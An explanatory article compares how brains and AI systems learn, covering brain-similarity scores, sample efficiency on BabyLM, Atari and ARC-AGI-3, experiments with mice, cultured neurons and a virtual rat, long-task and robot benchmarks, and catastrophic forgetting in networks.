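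The trend had reversed by 2023, when Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that newer, more accurate networks were worse at predicting activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a region that helps monkeys recognise objects. A network can evidently get better at a task without becoming more like a brain.

Other critics doubt that the scores measure the right thing. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023) that a network can predict brain activity well while relying on different features of a picture than people do. In an experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, people shown a cat with an elephant's skin mostly went by its shape and answered "cat", while standard networks relied mainly on the texture and tended to answer "elephant".

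The same problem affects studies of language. Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best language models predicted nearly all the explainable variation in some brain recordings of people reading. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined three such datasets in 2024. Earlier studies had often tested their formulas on recordings made close in time to those used for fitting. Because brain activity changes slowly, a trivial measure of closeness in time predicted these recordings better than the language models did. Untrained language models also scored surprisingly well, but only because their activity reflected sentence length and position in the passage.

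Even a valid score of how similar a network is to a brain may be weak evidence of how the brain learns. In *Local learning is all you need*, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) trained several versions of a predictive coding network on videos. They then compared the networks with brain scans of people looking at 515 pictures, checking whether pairs of pictures that produced similar activity in the brain also produced similar activity in the network. Their main version had no error signals passing between its levels. Across seven visual areas, it matched the brain significantly better than two standard image networks in 7 of 14 comparisons, and never significantly worse.

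This is good evidence that local learning can produce brain-like activity. But two other versions with the same design, which did pass error signals between levels, did better in 16 of 28 comparisons and worse in two. The similarity therefore doesn't seem to depend on local learning, and may come more from the network's design or from training on video instead of labelled photographs. Two versions that followed the classic theory of predictive coding more closely, by subtracting predictions from the incoming signal, did worse than the standard networks in 21 of 28 comparisons.

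## How much experience animals, people and machines need

Another way to compare brains and machines is by their sample efficiency, or how little experience they need to reach a given level of performance. If one learner needs 1,000 examples to reach 90% accuracy and another needs 10, the second is 100 times as sample-efficient on that task at that level. The ratio may be quite different at 60% accuracy.

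### What makes a comparison fair

A child who learns the word "zebra" from one picture already knows about animals, legs and stripes. An untrained network must first learn to tell a stripe from a shadow, so comparing only how many zebra pictures each needs makes the network look like a worse learner than it is.

How much experience a learner needs also depends on its senses. A child usually hears "ball" while someone is holding or throwing one, whereas a text-only model has to work out the meaning from other words. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, with transcripts of what people said nearby. The recordings covered about 1% of the child's waking hours over the period. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network picked the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

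Comparisons of experience also depend on what counts as one example. A model that reads the same book ten times can be counted as having one book's worth of experience or ten. A game can be measured in hours, moves or points scored, and a learner that looks fast on one measure may look slow on another.

### Words heard and words read

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Current language models typically train on trillions, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Developers rarely publish the figure for their newest models, but Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words. A child who heard 7 million words a year would need almost 4 million years to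 hear that many.

Qwen3's text covered 119 languages and dialects, computer code, and far more science and law than any 12-year-old knows, so the difference in word count doesn't make children hundreds of thousands of times better at learning language. A fairer test is to give a model as many words as a child hears and see what it learns.

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, does this. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats near the door are asleep" and "the cats near the door is asleep". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Another test, EWoK, checks basic knowledge of the world in a similar way, using pairs of sentences in which one makes more sense in a given situation.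 The table shows how GPT-BERT, the winner in 2024, scored on both tests.

| Test | Guessing | 10 million words | 100 million words | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50% | 81.2% | 86.1% | 88.6% |
| World knowledge (EWoK) | 50% | 54.6% | 58.4% | about 95% |

A child-sized amount of text is therefore nearly enough for a model to learn the grammar in this test, but the model learns very little about the world from it. Children can learn that a dropped cup falls without being told. Adding pictures has not yet closed this gap in knowledge, since no entry in the 2024 track for text and images beat the organisers' baseline models.

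The grammar score also does not reflect some weaknesses. Small models trained on this kind of text partly learn how a question word relates to a gap later in the sentence, as in "What did the boy eat?", but they often fail to apply the pattern to other sentence types.

Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) reported on the next round in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. The organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text, because some earlier entrants had gone through it hundreds of times. They also added a track in which a small model could learn from a larger model's feedback. Some entries beat the best of previous years, mostly through new training objectives or network designs. The feedback track is less comparable to a child's learning, because the larger model learned from far more text than any parent has read.

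*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added a track to the fourth challenge for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. The organisers' best baseline averaged 38.9 points on it. Before the final results, one entrant reported an average of about 45 to 47 for its own model, in a description hosted by FriendliAI. The model chose the grammatical sentence 85% of the time in English and 92% in Dutch. But it was right only 58% of the time when judging whether one English sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would give 33%, and people get about 92%.

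Even for these models, only 39% of the training text in the first challenge resembled children's experience, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025). The rest, which included Wikipedia, probably helps the models with facts and formal grammar but may hurt them on everyday knowledge that people don't bother to write down.

### Two hours of Atari

In 2015, researchers at DeepMind showed that one learning program, DQN, could master dozens of Atari games from the picture on the screen and the score. It played each game for the equivalent of 38 days. The professional games tester they compared it with had practised each one for about two hours.

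Atari 100k, a benchmark from 2020, gives programs about as much practice as the tester had. A program may make 100,000 moves in each of 26 games. Each move lasts four frames and the games run at 60 frames per second, so this takes an hour and 51 minutes. The usual measure of success is the human-normalised score:

(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

The random score comes from pressing buttons at random. A result of 1, or 100%, means the program did as well as the tester. Researchers still use the 2015 study's human scores, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) notes.

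EfficientZero passed this mark in 2021, with a median of 109% over the 26 games. It learned a model of each game that predicted the results of its moves, and used the model to search several moves ahead. It could therefore test many moves in the model without using any of its 100,000 moves in the game. BBF reached roughly human level in 2023 without searching ahead. It used a much larger network than usual, trained on each stored moment many times, and periodically reset part of the network to keep it from relying too heavily on what it learned first.

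EfficientZero V2 raised the median to about 129% in 2024, and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still called it the best system. Some newer systems are designed to be simpler or more general rather than to score higher. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 110% with one model for all the games, whereas most earlier systems trained a new network for each game.

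A program can average 100% and still play some games worse than a person. The table combines the tester's scores with those of a program described in *NASDAQ* (2026).

| Game | Random play | Human tester | NASDAQ | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 75 | 624% |
| Assault | 222 | 742 | 676 | 87% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 17 | 53% |
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 1,183 | 14% |
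| Bank Heist | 14 | 753 | 35 | 3% |

Across these and five more of the games, NASDAQ's mean is 87% and its median is 14%. Without Boxing, the mean would fall to 27%. The strongest systems score higher, but a few easy wins inflate any mean in the same way.

The human data are also limited, because they come mostly from one professional. He already knew what a ball, a ladder and an enemy were before he started, whereas the programs began with random weights.

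### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The designers tried to make existing knowledge matter less. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures and rely only on "core knowledge", such as the ideas that objects persist, that things can be inside or outside one another, and that some objects pursue goals. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

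The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, its score for the level is

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. The formula printed in the foundation's paper applies the limit before squaring, but *VISTA* (2026), which uses the official scoring program, applies it after squaring. Applying it afterwards agrees with the foundation's statement that no level can score more than 115%.

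Later levels count for more, because they combine what the player should have learned earlier. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. Suppose people need ten actions for each level, and a model finishes the first four levels in 10, 20, 20 and 40 actions. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.0625. The game score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.0625 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 0.167.

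The model finished four of the five levels but scored only 17%. A game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 here.

ARC Prize set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 by testing members of the public in San Francisco. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 458 participants, who each had one attempt at a game they had never seen. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it.

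The foundation often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. In the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, participants finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Only 2 of 14 people finished bp35, while all 10 who played r11l finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A score of 100% is therefore well above what a typical person achieves.

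### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was the best model at the March release, scoring 0.50%. Its successor Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, scored 62.7% with the "Standard" harness and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter" harness.

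A harness is the program that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. With the Standard harness, the model can write notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses a long history so the model can keep using it.

OpenAI's experiments with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggest how much this can matter. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, without changing the model's weights, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much.

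| Model | Games | Memory between moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | semi-private | official setting | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | semi-private | official setting | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | official setting | 13.3% |
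| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | reasoning kept, history summarised | 38.3% |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrected the site's own coverage, points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still about an eightfold improvement. As of early October 2026, no model appears to have a higher verified score with the Standard harness.

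The 99.9% score may be the better one to compare with people's results, since human players remember their reasoning between moves. It is a poor comparison with older scores because the models that earned them didn't have the same help. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies could make the comparison between them unequal. He considers this acceptable if the settings and cost are clearly reported.

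ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, which fits the 99.9% result much better than the 62.7% one. So a machine can now learn small, unfamiliar games in about as few moves as people, provided it keeps its earlier reasoning.

Models and people still play under different conditions. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason at any length before each one. The model also receives the grid as text, while a person sees a picture. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, limits performance on these games. The foundation had concluded the opposite because Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a hand-built harness that used the same text format. But the harness may have helped with perception as well as strategy, and it didn't help at all on another game.

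Astra had also trained on a vast amount of material before it saw the first grid. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that some models' training data included many puzzles like those in its earlier benchmarks. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number code for colours, although nobody had told it the code. ARC-AGI-3 reduces this risk by keeping 110 of its 135 games private and making them unlike the public ones. The foundation also notes that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

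### Mice in a maze

Laboratory mice can seem to learn very slowly. In a common type of experiment, a mouse has to choose between two responses to a sight or sound, and it may need thousands of trials to become reliable. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, suspected that the task was the reason for this slowness. They let mice explore a dark maze overnight. Its corridors forked six times on the way to 64 dead ends, one of which supplied water.

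After about ten rewards, the mice were making the equivalent of ten correct two-way choices in a row to reach the water. Choosing at random would succeed once in 1,024 tries, so the mice had learned ten bits of information, or about one per reward. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that this was 1,000 times as fast as learning in the two-choice experiments. Many mice also improved suddenly, from one minute to the next.

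But the mice made about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour, so a mouse that took an hour to find its ten rewards would have had about 2,000 chances to learn how the corridors connect. Learning from that many decisions is still good, but much less mysterious than learning so quickly from ten rewards.

A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) tested mice in a reconfigurable three-dimensional maze. The mice learned a complicated route within a few rewards and applied this knowledge to similar routes. Computer models of their behaviour suggested that much of the learning happened before the first reward, while the mice were building a picture of the maze.

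The researchers then tested mutant mice that lack a neocortex and a hippocampus, the regions most often credited with fast learning and memory. These mice also learned the maze and remembered it for weeks. They were slower mainly because they explored less efficiently. The result comes from a preprint about one kind of task, but it is evidence against using the size of a simulated cortex, such as IBM's, to measure progress towards a mouse's abilities.

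Counts from other maze studies also need careful interpretation, because the animals have often been trained beforehand. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* describes eight mice that went through four large mazes in turn. The mice took fewer unnecessary steps as they got used to each maze. Before entering the first one, they had already learned in a small practice maze that a signal meant a reward.

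### Neurons that play Pong

In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs connected living neurons in a dish to a simple version of the game Pong. They described the system, DishBrain, in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*. The cells came from mouse embryos or human stem cells and grew on a chip covered with electrodes. The experiment worked as a loop:

1. Electrodes in one area stimulated the neurons in a pattern that depended on the ball's position.
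2. The program compared the activity in two other areas and moved the paddle up or down accordingly.
3. If the paddle hit the ball, the neurons received a short, predictable stimulus. If it missed, they received several seconds of random stimulation.

The researchers reported that the cultures appeared to learn within five minutes, but not in control conditions. They explained this with the theory that neurons act to make their inputs more predictable. The improvement was modest, and the cultures still often missed the ball.

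Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) later reported, in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, that the cultures did better than deep reinforcement learning on several measures. In deep reinforcement learning, a many-layered network learns from rewards by trial and error. The researchers gave three standard programs, DQN, A2C and PPO, about as much play as the cultures had.

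This result is weakened by the choice of programs for comparison, because none of the three was built to learn from little experience. DQN, for example, played each Atari game for 38 days. EfficientZero or BBF would be a fairer comparison. "Equal samples" is also hard to define, because a program gets one input per move while living cells receive and respond to signals continuously. Khajehnejad and several of his colleagues worked for Cortical Labs, which sells computers containing living neurons, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

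In 2023, Fuat Balcı and colleagues argued in the journal that had published the original study that its results did not justify calling the cultures sentient or intelligent. Their criticism leaves open whether the cells learned. Random stimulation after a miss might disrupt the activity that led to it, while activity that leads to hits continues. The culture would then play better for a while without storing much about the game. Testing the cultures with feedback turned off, hours or days after practice, would help distinguish this effect from learning.

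### A better rule or a better start

There are two main explanations for why people and animals often need so little experience. Their brains may have a better learning rule, which gets more out of each example, or they may start with more of the answer, from evolution and earlier experience.

Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested the second explanation in 2018. They made a simple video game with ladders, a key and monsters, then redrew it, without changing the rules, to remove the clues that people rely on. In some versions, objects no longer looked like what they were, or blended into the background. People took about two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 minutes when most of the clues were gone, while a reinforcement-learning program did about equally well on most versions. The players' brains had the same learning rule throughout, so much of their advantage must have come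 from what they already knew.

Machine results on ARC-AGI-3 support the same conclusion. Developers train large models with backpropagation, the method that takes days of play to master an Atari game when it starts from random weights. After pretraining, a model trained this way can learn a new game in about as few actions as a person, without changing its weights while it plays. The later models may have used better training methods as well as more data, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed only the starting point.

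Mice also seem to begin with useful assumptions. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* describes how mice in a new arena learned the shortest route to shelter before anything had threatened them. According to the paper, they learned the layout from experience but didn't need to learn which escape routes were worth taking.

The learning method also affects how much experience a system needs. DQN and EfficientZero both started from random weights, yet EfficientZero reached human level with a five-hundredth of the experience. In the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, GPT-BERT scored 86% on grammar after training on 100 million words, while the organisers' two baseline models scored 73% and 69% with the same limit. None of these systems started with an advantage over the systems it was compared with, so the gains came from better designs and better use of the same data.

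Cultured neurons could in principle be the best test of the brain's learning rule, because they have the synapses of a living brain without the wiring that evolution gives a whole animal. If they beat the most sample-efficient programs at a game that was new to both, that would be good evidence that biological synapses learn better. The existing comparison is too weak to show this.

The two explanations also overlap, because a good start can include a good way of learning. Evolution shaped the brain's learning rules as well as its wiring, and pretraining gives a language model a general ability to pick up patterns in its input.

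For new games, the evidence suggests that the human advantage comes mostly from what people start with. The explanation is less clear for language. Children learn to speak from far fewer words than today's large models are trained on, and nobody knows how much of that difference comes from innate structure, from seeing and touching things, or from a better learning rule. Researchers could separate these by training networks on a child's full stream of sights, sounds and conversation, once starting from random weights and once from built-in rules no larger than a genome. If neither version learned as well as the child, a better learning rule would be the more likely explanation.

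## What trained machines can do and whether they keep learning

A machine may need far more practice than an animal and still end up with the same skill. Rats are a good first test of this. IBM's 2007 simulation of a rat-sized brain had no body and no task, but a far simpler network has since learned to move a rat's body.

### A virtual rat

Researchers at Harvard and Google DeepMind built a virtual rat that copies the movements of real ones. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, describe how they did it:

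1. Six cameras filmed rats moving freely in a round arena for 607 hours. Electrodes recorded neurons in either the motor cortex or the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region that also helps control movement.
2. A program located 23 points on the rat's body in each frame and fitted a jointed skeleton to them.
3. The researchers chose 847 five-second clips that covered the rats' range of behaviour, such as walking, rearing and grooming.
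4. Fifty times a second, an artificial network received the state of the virtual body and the real rat's movements over the next fraction of a second. It produced a turning force for each of 38 joints, and a physics program moved the body.
5. The closer the virtual rat came to the real movement, the more reward the network earned. It learned by trial and error.

Engineers call the result an inverse dynamics model. It is a function

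a = f(s, s*),

where s is the current state of the body, s* is the desired state and a is the set of forces that leads from one to the other. The function is hard to learn because the right forces depend on the body's weight and speed and on which feet are touching the ground.

The trained network could also copy movements that were not in its training clips. Small errors added up, so the virtual rat slowly drifted from the real rat's position, and the program reset it whenever the gap grew too large.

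The researchers then tried to predict how many spikes each real neuron would fire in each 20-millisecond window. They made one set of predictions from measurements of the rat's movement, such as its joint angles and speeds, and another from the activity of the artificial network as it copied the same movement. In both brain regions, the network's activity predicted the spikes better than any of the movement measurements. Networks that were better at imitation tended to resemble the brain more closely. When the researchers made the virtual body or its head heavier or lighter, both the imitation and the predictions often got worse.

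Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Author Correction* that a programming error had excluded many neurons. Fixing it raised the number of neurons from 2,092 to 3,831 and left the conclusions unchanged.

This is good evidence that these regions help turn intended movements into forces, but much weaker evidence that a machine can do what a rat does. The network was given the real rat's next movements, so it never had to select between grooming and looking for food. Some of the same researchers had earlier trained a virtual rodent to pursue its own goals, but in only four tasks, which included jumping over gaps and searching a maze.

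The virtual rat can walk, rear and groom. Its network compresses each intended movement into 60 numbers before calculating the forces. IBM's simulation, by contrast, had 442 billion synapses but had nothing to control.

### Mice against trained networks

*Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition that compared mice and artificial networks on the same task in a virtual landscape of trees, shrubs and moving shadows. Each mouse ran on a floating ball surrounded by screens, with its head held still, and had five seconds to reach a grey object. If it succeeded, it received a few drops of water. Mice took about 13 sessions to reach expert level, defined as reaching the object at full distance in at least 70% of trials.

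Entrants trained networks to do the same from small black-and-white images. They could practise in clear conditions and in fog. The organisers then added three other visual disturbances that they had kept secret, and calculated

score = (average success rate + lowest success rate) / 2.

The second term penalises a network that does well on average but fails in one condition. According to the organisers' website, Mouse vs AI, a modest change in the images can ruin a network's performance, whereas mice that had trained for a few hours in clear conditions performed only slightly less well when the view got worse. The organisers' baseline networks often failed.

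The winners did much better. Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, report an average success rate of 96.8% and a lowest rate of 94.0%, for a score of 95.4%. Their network had only two layers for processing images. A 24-layer network they also tried reached 81% on average and 51% at worst, so the early failures were at least partly due to design.

The winning network's success rate is well above the 70% required to class a mouse as an expert, but that was a minimum, and mice have concerns besides the task. They perform worse as they drink their fill, and a session ends when they lose interest. An agent that loses only a point for failing has no reason to be careful. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, 2025) reports that trained agents in a task with a predator took risks that mice assess and avoid.

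The competition's second contest was to predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of mice doing the task. Pham's team won that too, with a network that had 16 image-processing layers. It was a different network from the one that did best at the task itself.

### Mathematics and long tasks

On some tasks, machines have improved so quickly that the tests no longer measure them well. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest, research-level part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and later solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the test saturated.

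The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The change of problems can explain only a little of the improvement. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were impossible to get right, a score of 5% would have meant solving about 9% of the rest.

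A more important limit is that each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, and often work for months without knowing whether an answer exists.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can handle. It first times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, roughly of the form

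p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β log₂(h / t))),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 16 hours and β is 0.7, the model succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person about four hours. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and a model may finish in a fraction of the human time.

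METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, the estimate depends on a handful of very long tasks, and one more success or failure can move it by hours. A correction to the statistical method in March 2026 also lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

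METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, while much of an employee's work depends on knowing the organisation and its unfinished work. A horizon of 16 hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for two days.

### Robots in homes and workplaces

Robots have improved too, but they are much less reliable. In September 2026, the California company Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 rented homes that they had never entered. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and put them away, or make a bed. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported that they succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56% (*机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活*, 2026). Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of footage.

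Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* explains that a trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task. Figure had trained the robots to do the chores, but not in the test homes. Its new model, Helix 2.5, had first learned from a large dataset of human behaviour. Without that first stage, the same training on the chores produced a success rate of 9%. As with new video games, most of the ability to cope with an unfamiliar place came from earlier experience.

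The figures are the company's own, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has independently reviewed them. Even by these figures, the robots are far from useful. If each chore has a 56% chance of success regardless of the others, a robot asked to do all three each day would finish them on about 18% of days.

The table compares this test with two others. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes a low-cost set of robot tasks that other laboratories can rebuild. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a November 2026 test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid.

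| System | Test | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5 | three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes | 237 of 420 | 56% |
| One robot model in *VLA-REPLICA* | five simple tasks in a rebuilt set-up | 12 of 25 | 48% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | ten tasks in simulation | 61 of 100 | 61% |

In the *VLA-REPLICA* test, the robot put bread on a plate in four of five attempts but opened an oven in one. With so few attempts at each task, some of the difference may be due to chance.

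In the simulated test, all nine language models steered the robot perfectly around packages in a warehouse. But they got no laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed only five dishes in the rack. They struggled mainly with grasping. When the testers added a fragile dish and warned the models about it, seven of the nine broke it at least once.

These failures don't all come from the models. In a separate experiment, Astra tried to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms and succeeded in five of ten attempts. With better control software and the same model, it succeeded in all ten, and the typical attempt took four minutes instead of nearly 17.

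π0.7, a model from the start-up Physical Intelligence, can combine skills that it learned separately. Physical Intelligence (2026), in *π0.7*, reports that it enabled a robot to fold laundry although no robot of that type had supplied laundry data. Wording still matters a great deal. In one test with an air fryer, the success rate rose from 5% to 95% after the researchers spent half an hour improving their instructions, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*.

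Robots do better in workplaces, where the job stays the same. In a ten-month pilot at a BMW factory, a robot made by Figure worked behind safety barriers, moving metal parts into position for welding. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour. Even so, people often remain on call. In an account published by Physical Intelligence, a customer praises an earlier model, π0.6, partly for causing "less fatigue for our remote intervention team".

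It is hard to say which robot model is best. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, by itcanthink, compares three public rankings and finds no consistent winner. Testing real robots is slow and expensive, and each ranking uses different tasks.

Nobody has given children Figure's test. Most five-year-olds could probably collect the toys in a stranger's living room, though few would make the bed well. Basic movement allows a better comparison. In 2012, Karen Adolph and colleagues found that toddlers learning to walk took about 2,400 steps and fell 17 times an hour. In 2021, Nathaniel Hunt and colleagues had wild squirrels leap to a perch from rods that bent by different amounts. The squirrels often landed badly at first, but none fell, and they adjusted to an unfamiliar rod within a few jumps.

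### Why networks forget

The squirrels improved with each jump, but Figure's robots used a fixed version of the network for each chore, so they were no better prepared for the thirtieth home than for the first. Developers could let a network keep changing its weights as it works, but new learning tends to damage old learning. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

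Learning a new task can make a machine worse at an old one, even if the machine is a single unit with two weights, both 0.5. In task A, the unit receives 1 and 1 and should output 1, which it does. In task B, it receives 1 and 0 and should output 0, but it outputs 0.5. Training on B alone lowers the first weight to 0 and leaves the second at 0.5, because the second input was 0. The unit now does B perfectly, but its output for A has fallen to 0.5.

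The unit could have learned both tasks, since weights of 0 and 1 give the right answer in both. But nothing in task B pushes the second weight up to 1.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) sorts the remedies into replaying old training examples, penalising changes to important weights, and adding capacity for new tasks. Replay completely solves the example, because the weights settle at 0 and 1 if training alternates between A and B.

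The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017. It minimises

L = L_B + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where L_B is the loss on the new task, wᵢ* is a weight's value after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, with L_B as half the squared error and λ and both values of F equal to 1, the first weight stops at 0.25. The unit then outputs 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, so it does neither task correctly. The penalty protects each weight separately and can't discover that raising one would make up for lowering the other.

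Giving task B its own weights would keep the network from getting worse at task A. But the network would grow with every task, and practice at one task would not improve its performance on the others.

### Measuring forgetting in language models

A standard measure compares a model's best past performance on each task with its performance at the end. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) gives it as

F = (1/(T − 1)) Σ maxₖ (aₖ,ᵢ − a_T,ᵢ),

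where T is the number of tasks, aₖ,ᵢ is the accuracy on task i after training on task k, and the sum covers every task but the last. Suppose a model learns three tasks. Its accuracy on the first falls from a peak of 80% to 60%, and on the second from 70% to 65%. The forgetting is the average of 20 and 5, or 12.5 percentage points.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports average forgetting of 18.5 points for a Qwen3 model trained on several tasks one after another. Training on medical exam questions caused most of it, lowering the model's accuracy on school mathematics by 32.5 points. When the researchers trained the model only on examples that called for moderate corrections, average forgetting fell to 4.3 points.

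*Thomson* (2026), which describes the continual training of very large models, reports that such sudden losses are now unusual in large models. Models more often lose particular abilities slowly, which is harder to notice, so the project tested many separate abilities throughout training. The Qwen3 result suggests that a narrow set of new examples can still cause a sharp drop.

An average can hide this erosion if one ability improves while another declines. *Replay on Demand* (2026) avoids the problem by counting only losses. For each kind of general text o, it compares the updated model's loss ℓ with the original model's:

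F = Σ wₒ max(0, ℓ_new(o) − ℓ_old(o)).

Here wₒ is the weight given to that kind of text. If the loss rises by 0.10 on computer code and falls by 0.10 on history, each with a weight of 0.5, a plain average is zero, but this measure gives 0.05. The method uses a similar signal to guide its replay of old material during training.

A network can lose its ability to learn as it trains on new tasks, so preventing forgetting isn't enough for lifelong learning. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of tasks in succession, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of picture apart. A network could reach 89% accuracy on early tasks but only 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Regularly resetting a few little-used units preserved the ability to learn.

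### How brains protect old memories

James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that brains avoid catastrophic forgetting by using two memory systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores individual experiences and keeps them fairly separate. The neocortex learns slowly and extracts what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus later reactivates its memories, so the neocortex learns from new experiences mixed with old ones. In the two-weight example, this would be like storing task A and replaying it while learning task B.

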